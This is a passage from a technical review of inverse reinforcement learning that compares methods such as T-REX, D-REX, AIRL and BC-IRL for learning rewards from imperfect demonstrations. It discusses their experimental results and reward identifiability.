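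This sampling rule itself adds the information that later states tend to be better. That is reasonable for a game in which the player clears bricks, but it would be misleading in a task where the aim is to preserve a starting state that is as good as any other.

### Results with true and noisy rankings

In their main experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by the true game score. They then repeated the experiment with rankings by online workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better one. Six votes were collected for each pair, and the majority decided. The table gives the average true score of the best of three trained policies.

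| Game | Demonstrators' average | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
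| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it more than doubled the best score. This is a much stronger result than beating a cloned policy or the average demonstration. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of three policies, and someone without the true score couldn't be sure of picking the same one.

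The demonstrators were also weak. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with an earlier method whose demonstrations were on average 38 times better. The T-REX policy that scored 747 on Seaquest surpassed its own demonstrators but still played badly, since the best demonstration for the earlier method scored 101,120.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards captured the aim of each game by using them to score runs much better than any demonstration. The predicted returns tracked the true ones well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and these results are the best evidence that a learned reward can extrapolate. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, although the policy trained on it still lost by less than the best demonstrator did.

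The huge gain in Q*bert is poor evidence for extrapolation, because the learned reward tracked true returns badly in that game. The policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations. A policy can therefore far surpass its demonstrators even if its reward is a poor guide to good play.

In Hero, where T-REX scored nothing, the player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls and rescuing people. Results were similar with recordings of human novices, which Brown and colleagues again ranked by true score. T-REX averaged 6,869 in Q*bert against a best human score of 875, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders, and 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Like Hero, both games combine mazes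 with several objectives.

T-REX also failed with Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. In the better of two sets of demonstrations, the best run covered a distance of 54.6, but the policy trained on the learned reward covered 7.3. On the other two robots, T-REX's policies travelled further than the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. The robots' reward combined the learned part with a hand-written penalty for large forces.

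T-REX tolerates a moderately inaccurate ranking. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking for a one-legged robot, performance held up well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The workers' rankings were often less accurate than that, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The accuracy of the ranking alone doesn't predict how well T-REX will do. The workers ordered about 63% of the pairs correctly in Beam Rider and 59% in Enduro, yet T-REX did very well in Beam Rider and scored almost nothing in Enduro.

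A policy can also do well on whatever explains the ranking and neglect everything else. Shah and colleagues found that T-REX learned to keep a pole upright almost perfectly, but moved the cart from side to side far more than the demonstrators had. This didn't affect the true score, which counted only the pole, but it would have mattered if the demonstrators had cared about the cart.

### Where the ranking comes from

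Ranking demonstrations by the true score gives the learner information about a score that is supposed to be hidden. T-REX receives only the order and still has to work out what makes one run better than another, but the order is perfectly accurate, which a person's judgement rarely is. Researchers still test methods this way. For example, *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) takes good demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward and bad ones from agents trained on its opposite, and uses the true reward to rank them.

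People may not need to rank a whole dataset. *TROFI* (2025) describes a method that learns a T-REX reward from a ranked part of a fixed dataset, then uses that reward to score every step in the dataset.

If the demonstrator is still learning, the order of the demonstrations can replace the ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this with the simulated robots by treating later runs as better. The policies beat the best demonstration in all the tests with the running and one-legged robots, much as they had with true rankings. The assumption that later runs are better would fail for a demonstrator who was getting tired.

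Knowing a task's goal state can also help a learner surpass its demonstrators. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers demonstrators whose controls don't let them use everything a robot can do. Its method learns a reward for progress towards the goal, which allows the robot to find more efficient paths than the demonstrators could show it. The method doesn't suit tasks without a specific goal state.

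### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), the method that Brown, Goo and Niekum propose, needs no one to rank anything. It creates worse behaviour on purpose:

1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level $\varepsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise acts normally.
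3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a policy on the reward.

The extra information is the assumption that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the behaviour worse. This is plausible for most skills, and Brown and colleagues found that the clones' true scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. The ranking also gives evidence about individual features. A feature that is more common in noisier runs is probably bad, and one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

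The weakness of the ranking is that noise makes the behaviour both worse and less like the demonstrator's. Suppose the clone in the grid follows the 24-step walk. Noise lengthens its route, so a penalty for every step fits the ranking, and a policy trained on that penalty takes 18 steps. But noise also pushes the clone off the recorded cells, so a penalty for every unrecorded cell fits the ranking too, and that penalty does not favour a shorter route.

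D-REX nonetheless beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On a simulated running robot, it scored 973 from a single demonstration that scored 188. On the one-legged Hopper, it scored 2,072 against a best demonstration of 1,168, though GAIL scored 2,700. GAIL's reward favours longer runs, which may explain how a method designed to match the demonstrator did so well.

The same incentive could help D-REX in the Atari games, because its training procedure maps the learned reward to between 0 and 1, so every extra step adds to the total. Brown and colleagues checked this by training policies with only a reward of 1 per step.

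| Game | Demonstrators' average | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The learned reward produced better policies than the constant one in every game except Pong, so it contained useful information. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a policy could beat the best demonstration just by trying to stay alive. Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence for D-REX, because policies trained on the constant reward scored below the best demonstration there.

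Brown and colleagues also had to add some knowledge by hand. Without it, the learned reward often gave a small positive score for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen to collect that score. Brown and colleagues therefore added four recordings per game in which the player did nothing, and ranked them last. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

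### A condition that guarantees improvement

The D-REX paper also proves when a policy trained on a learned reward must beat the demonstrators' average true return. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $e$ in any state. Improvement is certain if

$$\text{best possible return} - \text{demonstrators' average return} \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

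Here $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is the feature-count error, the largest difference in any feature's expectation between the learned policy and the truly optimal policy.

The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall below the optimal one. Under the learned reward, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon_\Phi$, because the weights add up to at most 1. Switching to the true reward changes each policy's return by at most $e$ per step, or $e/(1-\gamma)$ over a discounted run, and so adds at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ to the gap. If the demonstrators fall short of the optimal policy by more than $\varepsilon_\Phi + 2e/(1-\gamma)$, the learned policy outperforms them.

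For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$, $e = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_\Phi = 0.2$, the threshold is

$$0.2 + \frac{2\times 0.05}{1-0.9} = 1.2.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest conceivable return is 10, so the demonstrators must fall short of the best possible return by more than 12% of 10. Poor demonstrators therefore make the condition easier to meet, and no learned reward can meet it if the demonstrators are optimal.

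The condition is much harder to meet when rewards are rare. In the grid, the best return is 0.167 and the walks of 24 and 30 steps average 0.068, a shortfall of 0.099. Even if $\varepsilon_\Phi$ were zero, the learned reward would have to be within 0.005 of the true reward everywhere.

In practice, it is hard to put a useful limit on $e$ because it is the largest error in *any* state, including states that appear in no recording. One badly overrated screen in a video game is enough to make it large. Testing the reward on held-out comparisons measures how often it ranks familiar kinds of behaviour correctly, which doesn't limit $e$. Calculating $e$ would require the true reward, and calculating $\varepsilon_\Phi$ would require the optimal policy.

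Rankings also do not determine the scale of the reward, because they contain no information about how much better one run is than another. A learned reward equal to ten times the true one would lead to the right policy but have a large $e$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the Q*bert results show that policies can improve on their demonstrators without coming close to meeting it.

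### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Datasets often record who made each demonstration, even if nobody has ranked them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this to separate what demonstrators have in common from their individual mistakes. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator $i$ chooses actions with probability

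$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta_i\,Q_i(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action according to that person's own view of the reward. This view is the true reward plus a personal bias. The precision $\beta_i$ measures how consistently the person chooses actions that they consider good. In the grid, someone who often bumps into the edge by accident has low precision, and someone who walks around a harmless cell has a biased reward.

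IRLEED estimates the shared reward together with each demonstrator's bias and precision. More precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward. A policy trained on that reward could do better than any of the demonstrators, unlike one that matches their average.

In one test on the lunar-lander game, three simulated demonstrators had both low precision and biased rewards. Their average return was 0.46 times the best demonstrator's. IQ-Learn, which doesn't model skill, reached 0.68 times the best demonstrator's return, and IRLEED reached 1.28 times. The test favoured IRLEED, because it generated the demonstrators' mistakes from essentially the same formula that IRLEED assumes. On Hopper, with one run each from an expert, a partly trained policy and a barely trained policy, IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn, but worse than either method did with the expert's run alone.

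Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. A shared reward of zero, with a separate reward for each demonstrator, could fit the data just as well, so they penalise large individual biases. That penalty can't correct a mistake that every demonstrator makes. If they all avoid the same harmless cell, the simplest explanation under the model is that the cell is bad.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) also start from recordings labelled by demonstrator. They treat each person's data as a mixture of state-action pairs from an optimal policy and from a poor one, in unknown proportions. Suppose 90% of one person's pairs and 10% of another's come from the optimal policy, and both people supply the same amount of data. A pair that only the optimal policy produces will come from the first person nine times out of ten. A classifier can therefore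 learn which pairs are likely to be optimal by learning to predict who produced each one. Pan and colleagues use its output as a reward, and keep correcting it with the new policy's own runs. In simulated control tasks, the new policies did about as well as policies trained on the optimal data alone, even when only 5 to 15% of each person's data was optimal.

The classifier can sort the pairs into two groups, but it can't determine which group is good. If the first person were 10% optimal and the second 90%, with the two policies' roles reversed, the recordings would be the same. Pan and colleagues therefore need an expert to label one example.

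## Do demonstrations determine a reward that holds in new situations?

In the grid, the 18-step recording is optimal under the reward of 1 for entering the goal. It is also optimal under a "path reward" of 1 for each step spent on any of the 19 recorded cells, because a demonstrator who never leaves those cells earns the maximum possible. The two rewards lead to different behaviour when the agent starts somewhere else. From column 3, row 4, an agent trained on the path reward moves three cells down to the bottom row, where it can push against the outer edge forever, earning 1 per step without approaching the goal.

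The goal reward and the path reward both belong to the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, or within a stated distance of optimal. The set also contains a reward that is the same everywhere. More recordings of the same route do not help distinguish the goal reward from the path reward.

Which rewards fit the demonstrations depends on how demonstrators choose their actions. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider three common assumptions: demonstrators always take an optimal action; they are soft-optimal, meaning they maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness; or they favour actions with a high long-run value, as in IRLEED's formula. Under all three, many rewards remain possible even when the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly,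 and these rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment.

### Rewards that agree until the dynamics change

A simple formula generates a large family of equivalent rewards. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. When the agent leaves a state, it loses the amount it gained for arriving there, so over a whole run only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. The total reward of every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other kind of addition preserves the best policy under every possible dynamics, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) recount in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

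Shaping does no harm if the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. It causes problems when a learned reward depends only on the current state and action, because the reward is then based on where each action used to lead.

If $\Phi$ is the long-run value of each cell under the goal reward, the shaped reward is 0 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal and negative for every other move. Suppose a wall is then added across the right-hand column, just above the cell that is five steps from the goal. Moving up from that cell used to bring the agent closer to the goal, so its stored reward is still 0, although the wall now blocks the move. Stepping left to start the detour has a stored reward of −0.12, so a policy trained on the stored rewards pushes against the wall forever. If the reward had depended on where the agent ended up, each push would have had a reward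 of −0.07, and the detour would have been the best choice.

### What would pin the reward down

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much a soft-optimal demonstrator leaves open. They assume that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the weight $\lambda$ on the randomness bonus, and the demonstrator's policy in every state. The rewards that explain the policy are then

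$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state and $v$ can be any function of the state. In the grid, a reward has 400 entries, one for each of the four moves in 100 cells. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in a cell add up to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$.

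If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which scores each action by how likely the demonstrator is to take it. This reward fits even unlimited data perfectly, though it only describes the demonstrator's habits. The problem is that demonstrations don't show whether people take a step because they like the step itself or because they like where it leads.

One remedy, from economists who infer people's preferences from sequences of choices, is to supply the true reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a model of when a garage replaces its bus engines, for example, the anchor could be replacing the engine, with a reward based on the price of a new one. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) restates a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar that this determines the reward if the demonstrator is soft-optimal.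 How often the demonstrator takes each action shows how much better or worse it is than the anchor in the long run. The anchor's known reward then links the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it. This gives one equation per state, which is enough to solve for every state's value.

The result covers only the states that the demonstrator reaches, and it requires the anchor's reward to be correct. Because $v$ is free, a wrong anchor reward fits the recordings just as well, so we can't detect the mistake from them. Kang and colleagues point out that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward. Any solution to the reward problem also minimises the log-loss of cloning, but a policy can minimise that loss without satisfying the equations that fix the reward.

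A second environment can replace an anchor. Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward but face different dynamics or discount the future at different rates. In the grid, each has 100 unknown values, and requiring the same reward to explain both policies gives 400 equations for the 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that this fixes the reward up to a constant if the two problems differ enough. In the grid, a different discount factor would be enough. But if the two problems are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea of two experts with one reward.

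A deadline can also help determine the reward, because a demonstrator who is running out of time has fewer future steps to consider. Cao and colleagues give a condition under which changes in behaviour near the deadline determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows any final reward. Their condition holds in the grid for any deadline of 19 steps or more, because the agent can wait in the starting corner and can reach every cell within 18 moves.

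### Rewards that depend only on the state

All of these remedies need extra data. Fu and colleagues instead restrict the learned reward to depend only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, two candidate rewards can differ only by a shaping term that is the same for every action. The function $\Phi$ must then have the same value in all the states that can follow a given state. If chains of such equalities connect every state to every other, $\Phi$ is constant, and the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that when the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

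The grid satisfies the condition on chains only because of its outer edge. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every ordinary move changes the colour. With only these moves, the states that can follow a given cell would all have the same colour, so no chain would connect black to white. An agent that pushes against the edge stays on the same colour, which connects the two colours.

The path reward also depends only on the state, so this restriction doesn't exclude it. The learner can rule it out if we assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal and that the learner knows the policy in every cell. A soft-optimal demonstrator who only wanted to stay on the path would often stop or double back. For a demonstrator who is simply optimal, going straight to the goal is as good as any other way of staying on the path, so the learner can't tell from the recording which reward the demonstrator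 had.

Another option is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the reward that needs the fewest features, and an efficient approximate method can search for it. This assumes that real goals are simple, as did the earlier argument for learning rewards.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

The results so far assume optimal or soft-optimal demonstrators. Kim and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study what a learner can infer about the reward from several flawed demonstrators together. For each demonstrator $k$, the learner is given a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible return. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Each limit is a linear constraint, so the learner can search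 these rewards by linear programming. To put the limits on a common scale, Kim and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, and multiply returns by $1-\gamma$.

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of compatible rewards. Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which the set must shrink, and a version of the path reward shows why. Suppose the earlier demonstrators cover $N$ state-action pairs, and the reward is $1/N$ on each of those pairs and 0 elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward. A new demonstrator who spends a fraction $\alpha$ of their occupancy on other pairs falls short of optimal by $\alpha/N$, so any limit on this shortfall that is below $\alpha/N$ rules the reward out.

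In the grid, a second optimal demonstrator might go up the left-hand column and then along the top row. About 85% of this demonstrator's occupancy is new, more than enough to rule out the reward that marks only the first route. But a reward that marks both routes remains possible. A reward that marks everything any demonstrator did makes all of them optimal, however many there are, so no set of limits can exclude it.

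Kim and colleagues therefore try to recover a set of rewards rather than the single true reward. They imagine a truly optimal demonstrator, whom nobody has recorded, and the set contains every reward under which that demonstrator would be optimal. They measure error as the most that this demonstrator could fall short of optimal under any reward in the recovered set.

One of the two recovery theorems applies when a mixture of the recorded demonstrators comes close to the optimal one. The error is then at most the total absolute difference between their occupancy measures plus the mixture's average limit. For example, if the difference is 0.05 and the average limit is 0.02, the error is at most 0.07.

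The other theorem needs no good demonstrator, only enough variety. Call a reward wrong if the optimal demonstrator falls short by more than $\delta$ under it. For every wrong reward, the theorem requires some right reward and some recorded demonstrator $k$ that meet two conditions:

- Under the right reward, demonstrator $k$ falls short by at least $\varepsilon_k-\delta$, so the limit is nearly exact.
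- The optimal demonstrator's lead over $k$ is larger under the wrong reward than under the right one.

Under the wrong reward, $k$'s shortfall is the sum of the optimal demonstrator's shortfall, which is more than $\delta$, and the optimal demonstrator's lead over $k$, which is more than $\varepsilon_k-\delta$. The total exceeds $\varepsilon_k$, so the limit rules out the wrong reward. The error is therefore at most $\delta$. Finitely many demonstrators can be enough, even though there are infinitely many wrong rewards.

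The limits in this theorem are hard to set in practice, because they depend on how far a person falls short under a reward that nobody has written down. A generous limit excludes too little, while a strict one may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results.

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy IRL and the kind of ranking likelihood used by T-REX and D-REX can fail where their own approach succeeds. For each of the two, they construct datasets on which the bound from the theorem about close mixtures is arbitrarily small, yet the learned reward is always one under which the optimal demonstrator falls short by at least a fixed amount. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to frequent actions, including frequent mistakes. Rankings also provide no information about two demonstrators who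 are equally good at different things. Since Kim and colleagues chose the datasets to make these methods fail, the proof doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary data.

In the main experiment, the agent crosses a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that can move it elsewhere. Demonstrators ignore portals they don't know about. Each demonstrator supplied 100 recordings, and the limits were 0.1 throughout. The table gives the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

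| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator ever becomes good. For each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore it, so pooling their recordings mostly teaches the learner to ignore portals. The feasible-set method instead uses the limits to combine what each demonstrator knows.

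However, a reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure, because the policy that is optimal under the true reward is also optimal under it. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing, from the surviving set, the one under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by the widest margin. But a low shortfall doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the chosen reward would do well under the true reward, or that the chosen reward would still work if the portals moved.

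Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the other four. The researchers checked how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one error. The maximum entropy model's scores did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The feasible-set method averaged 70%, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five.

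### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner with only one demonstrator and no further information still has to choose a reward. It could pick any reward in the feasible set, which is optimistic, or look for the policy whose worst case over the set is least bad, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the set.

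That turns out to be simple, because the return is linear in the reward. If $d$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the new environment and $\bar r$ is the average of the candidate rewards, then

$$\text{average loss} = \text{average of the best returns} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a).$$

The policy affects only the last term, so the learner can plan with the single reward $\bar r$, the centroid of the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for the centroid and give an algorithm that estimates it offline from demonstrations alone.

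The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1 favours some policies before the learner has seen any data. Suppose an agent can enter room A directly or go through a hall to room B or room C, and only the rooms have rewards. If the small delay in the hall doesn't matter, the best room is beyond the hall two times out of three under these weights, so the learner would expect the demonstrator to use the hall. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely to be the one demonstrated.

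This gives the learner a principled default, but averaging can't reveal whether the demonstrator cared about the goal or the route.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested whether the state-only restriction helps in practice. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier as GAIL does, but the classifier has to score each step with a function of the form

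$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The learner keeps $g$ as its reward, while $h$ captures the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and training is perfect, then $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. In a simpler version, where $f$ is not split into $g$ and $h$, the learned reward becomes the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which only describes the demonstrator's habits.

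The first test used small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the learned reward could be compared with the true one. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. After the dynamics were replaced, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that could also depend on actions was only slightly better than random.

Fu and colleagues then ran two larger tests. In the first, a moving point had to reach a target in a maze. The way around the wall was on the left in the demonstrations and on the right in the test. In the second, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. The table gives average true scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories instead of single steps.

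| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Robot |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIRL | State only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy without retraining | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows are good evidence that the state-only restriction caused the difference in their results, because the method was otherwise the same. In the maze, the restricted reward worked almost as well as the true one. The robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated, but it scored less than half as much as a robot trained on the true reward. The restriction wasn't enough for GAN-GCL, which had trouble learning even the original task.

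Restricting the reward can also lower performance. On a simulated running robot whose body didn't change, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction. That would make sense if the true reward depended partly on the actions. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider the restriction too strict. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, they let the reward depend on actions, but only through a compressed description that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, their learned rewards matched the true rewards more closely than those from earlier adversarial methods and led to higher returns.

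### New starting points and targets

A state-only reward can still fail when the dynamics stay the same. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several maximum entropy methods on four short demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square from different sides, together forming an X. AIRL's reward was high along the X and low everywhere else, much like the path reward. It separated the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's very well, but gave an agent between the arms of the X little guidance on which way to go.

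Their alternative, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The policy first trains on the current reward for a while. BC-IRL then compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states, and differentiates through the policy's training step to find how to change the reward so that the next policy will match the demonstrator better. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to be useful outside the recorded states too. On the square, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every side.

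Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that didn't overlap with the old ones. After 5 million steps, BC-IRL's policies ended an average of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for an exact version of maximum entropy IRL. Each average comes from three training runs, and the standard errors for the other two methods were larger than their averages.

With three times as much training, AIRL's policies came within 0.08 of the goal. All four demonstrations ended at the centre, so AIRL's reward was also high there, and an agent that explored for long enough could find it. The reward was hard to learn from, but in this task it was high in roughly the right place. This result may not carry over to demonstrations that stop in different places, or to a reward as flat as the path reward in the grid.

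In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests used larger cubes. For each method, Szot and colleagues either applied the already trained policy in the new setting or used only the learned reward to train a new policy there.

| What moved to the new setting | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
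|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Clone | 86% | 56% | 35% |

Gavenski and Rodrigues's maze tests left out this comparison, which favours rewards. In the 40-centimetre cube, policies trained on even AIRL's reward did much better than any policy transferred unchanged. In the largest cube, with about 21 times the original volume, a policy trained on AIRL's reward did no better than a cloned policy. So a learned reward can transfer further than a policy, but how much further depends on how the method shapes the reward away from the data.

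When Szot and colleagues left the original cube out of the tests, the results for the largest cube were similar, at 78% for BC-IRL's reward and 34% for AIRL's. BC-IRL also did better with a simulated three-fingered hand and a single demonstration. The fingertips ended about half as far from their targets as they did with AIRL, though both distances were small. All of these tasks consist of reaching a point, so the method only had to learn a reward for getting closer.

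### Borrowing from related tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks can also show which features of a situation matter. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) learn a compressed state description shared by several source tasks and infer a reward defined on it. They intend the reward to work in new tasks with the same structure.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, consider a robot that has a few demonstrations of a new task and many of related ones. It can practise the new task but not the others. Their reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

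$$d(s,a) + \lambda\,\bigl[p(s) - p(s')\bigr].$$

The first part of the reward is shared between tasks. It comes from a classifier that receives a demonstration and a state-action pair, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would produce that pair. Liu and Zhang train the classifier on demonstrations of all the tasks, using pairs from other tasks and from the learner's own runs as negative examples. The second, corrective part rewards the robot for getting closer to the nearest expert state, using the function $p$ to estimate how many steps away it is.

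The corrective part is almost exactly a shaping term, with $\Phi = -\lambda p$ and a discount factor of 1, so if $p$ were fixed, it would do little to change which policy is best. It guides the robot back when it goes off course, as BC-IRL's smooth, bowl-shaped reward does, while the shared part has to determine what counts as doing the task.

Liu and Zhang compared the method with nine others on nine tasks: moving through a maze, stacking blocks and seven manipulation tasks such as opening a door. Starting positions varied, as did object positions in most tasks. The method had an average success rate of 81.2% and was best on eight of the nine tasks. Its lead over the best other method on each task averaged 24.7 percentage points. The lead was clear when opening a drawer (94% against 66%) but doubtful when locking a door (58% against 52%), where results varied widely between training runs.

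The older IRL methods did badly with so few demonstrations. GAIL averaged 36% and a version of AIRL trained on all the tasks averaged 26%, while a behavioural cloning policy trained on all the tasks reached 41%. When data is scarce, learning a reward can therefore work less well than cloning the demonstrations directly.

Removing either part of the reward or the related tasks lowered performance. In block stacking, going from two related tasks to four helped, but adding four more did not. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method no longer had a clear advantage over simpler ones, which suggests that the related tasks mainly make up for a lack of demonstrations of the new one.

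The experiment doesn't test whether a fixed reward transfers, because the method keeps updating the reward while the robot practises the new task. One of the comparison methods used a fixed reward learned in advance from the demonstrations. It averaged 15%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to policies exploiting the reward's errors.

### A test that could settle the question

A more decisive experiment would be to learn a reward, freeze it, and train new policies on it in many environments with different walls, bodies and goals. Researchers could start with Gavenski and Rodrigues's Labyrinth, learning a reward from demonstrations in its training mazes and training new policies on it in its test mazes, with the goal moved in some of them. The mazes are small enough for exact planning, which would show whether a reward is wrong or, like AIRL's on the square, only hard to learn from.

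The demonstrators should be people rather than programs trained on the true reward. Such programs come close to the optimal behaviour that most of the identification theorems assume, but people may not. Researchers should also add and remove the state-only restriction, the related tasks and the extra demonstrators one at a time on the same problems, because existing studies each test a different one on different problems.

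The most informative comparison would be with a hand-written reward for staying close to the recorded states, which contains no information about the goal beyond where the demonstrators went. If policies trained on a learned reward did no better in the altered mazes than policies trained on this hand-written one, the learned reward would also be rewarding only closeness to the demonstrators' paths.

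## Can a policy be trained on the learned reward without exploiting its errors?

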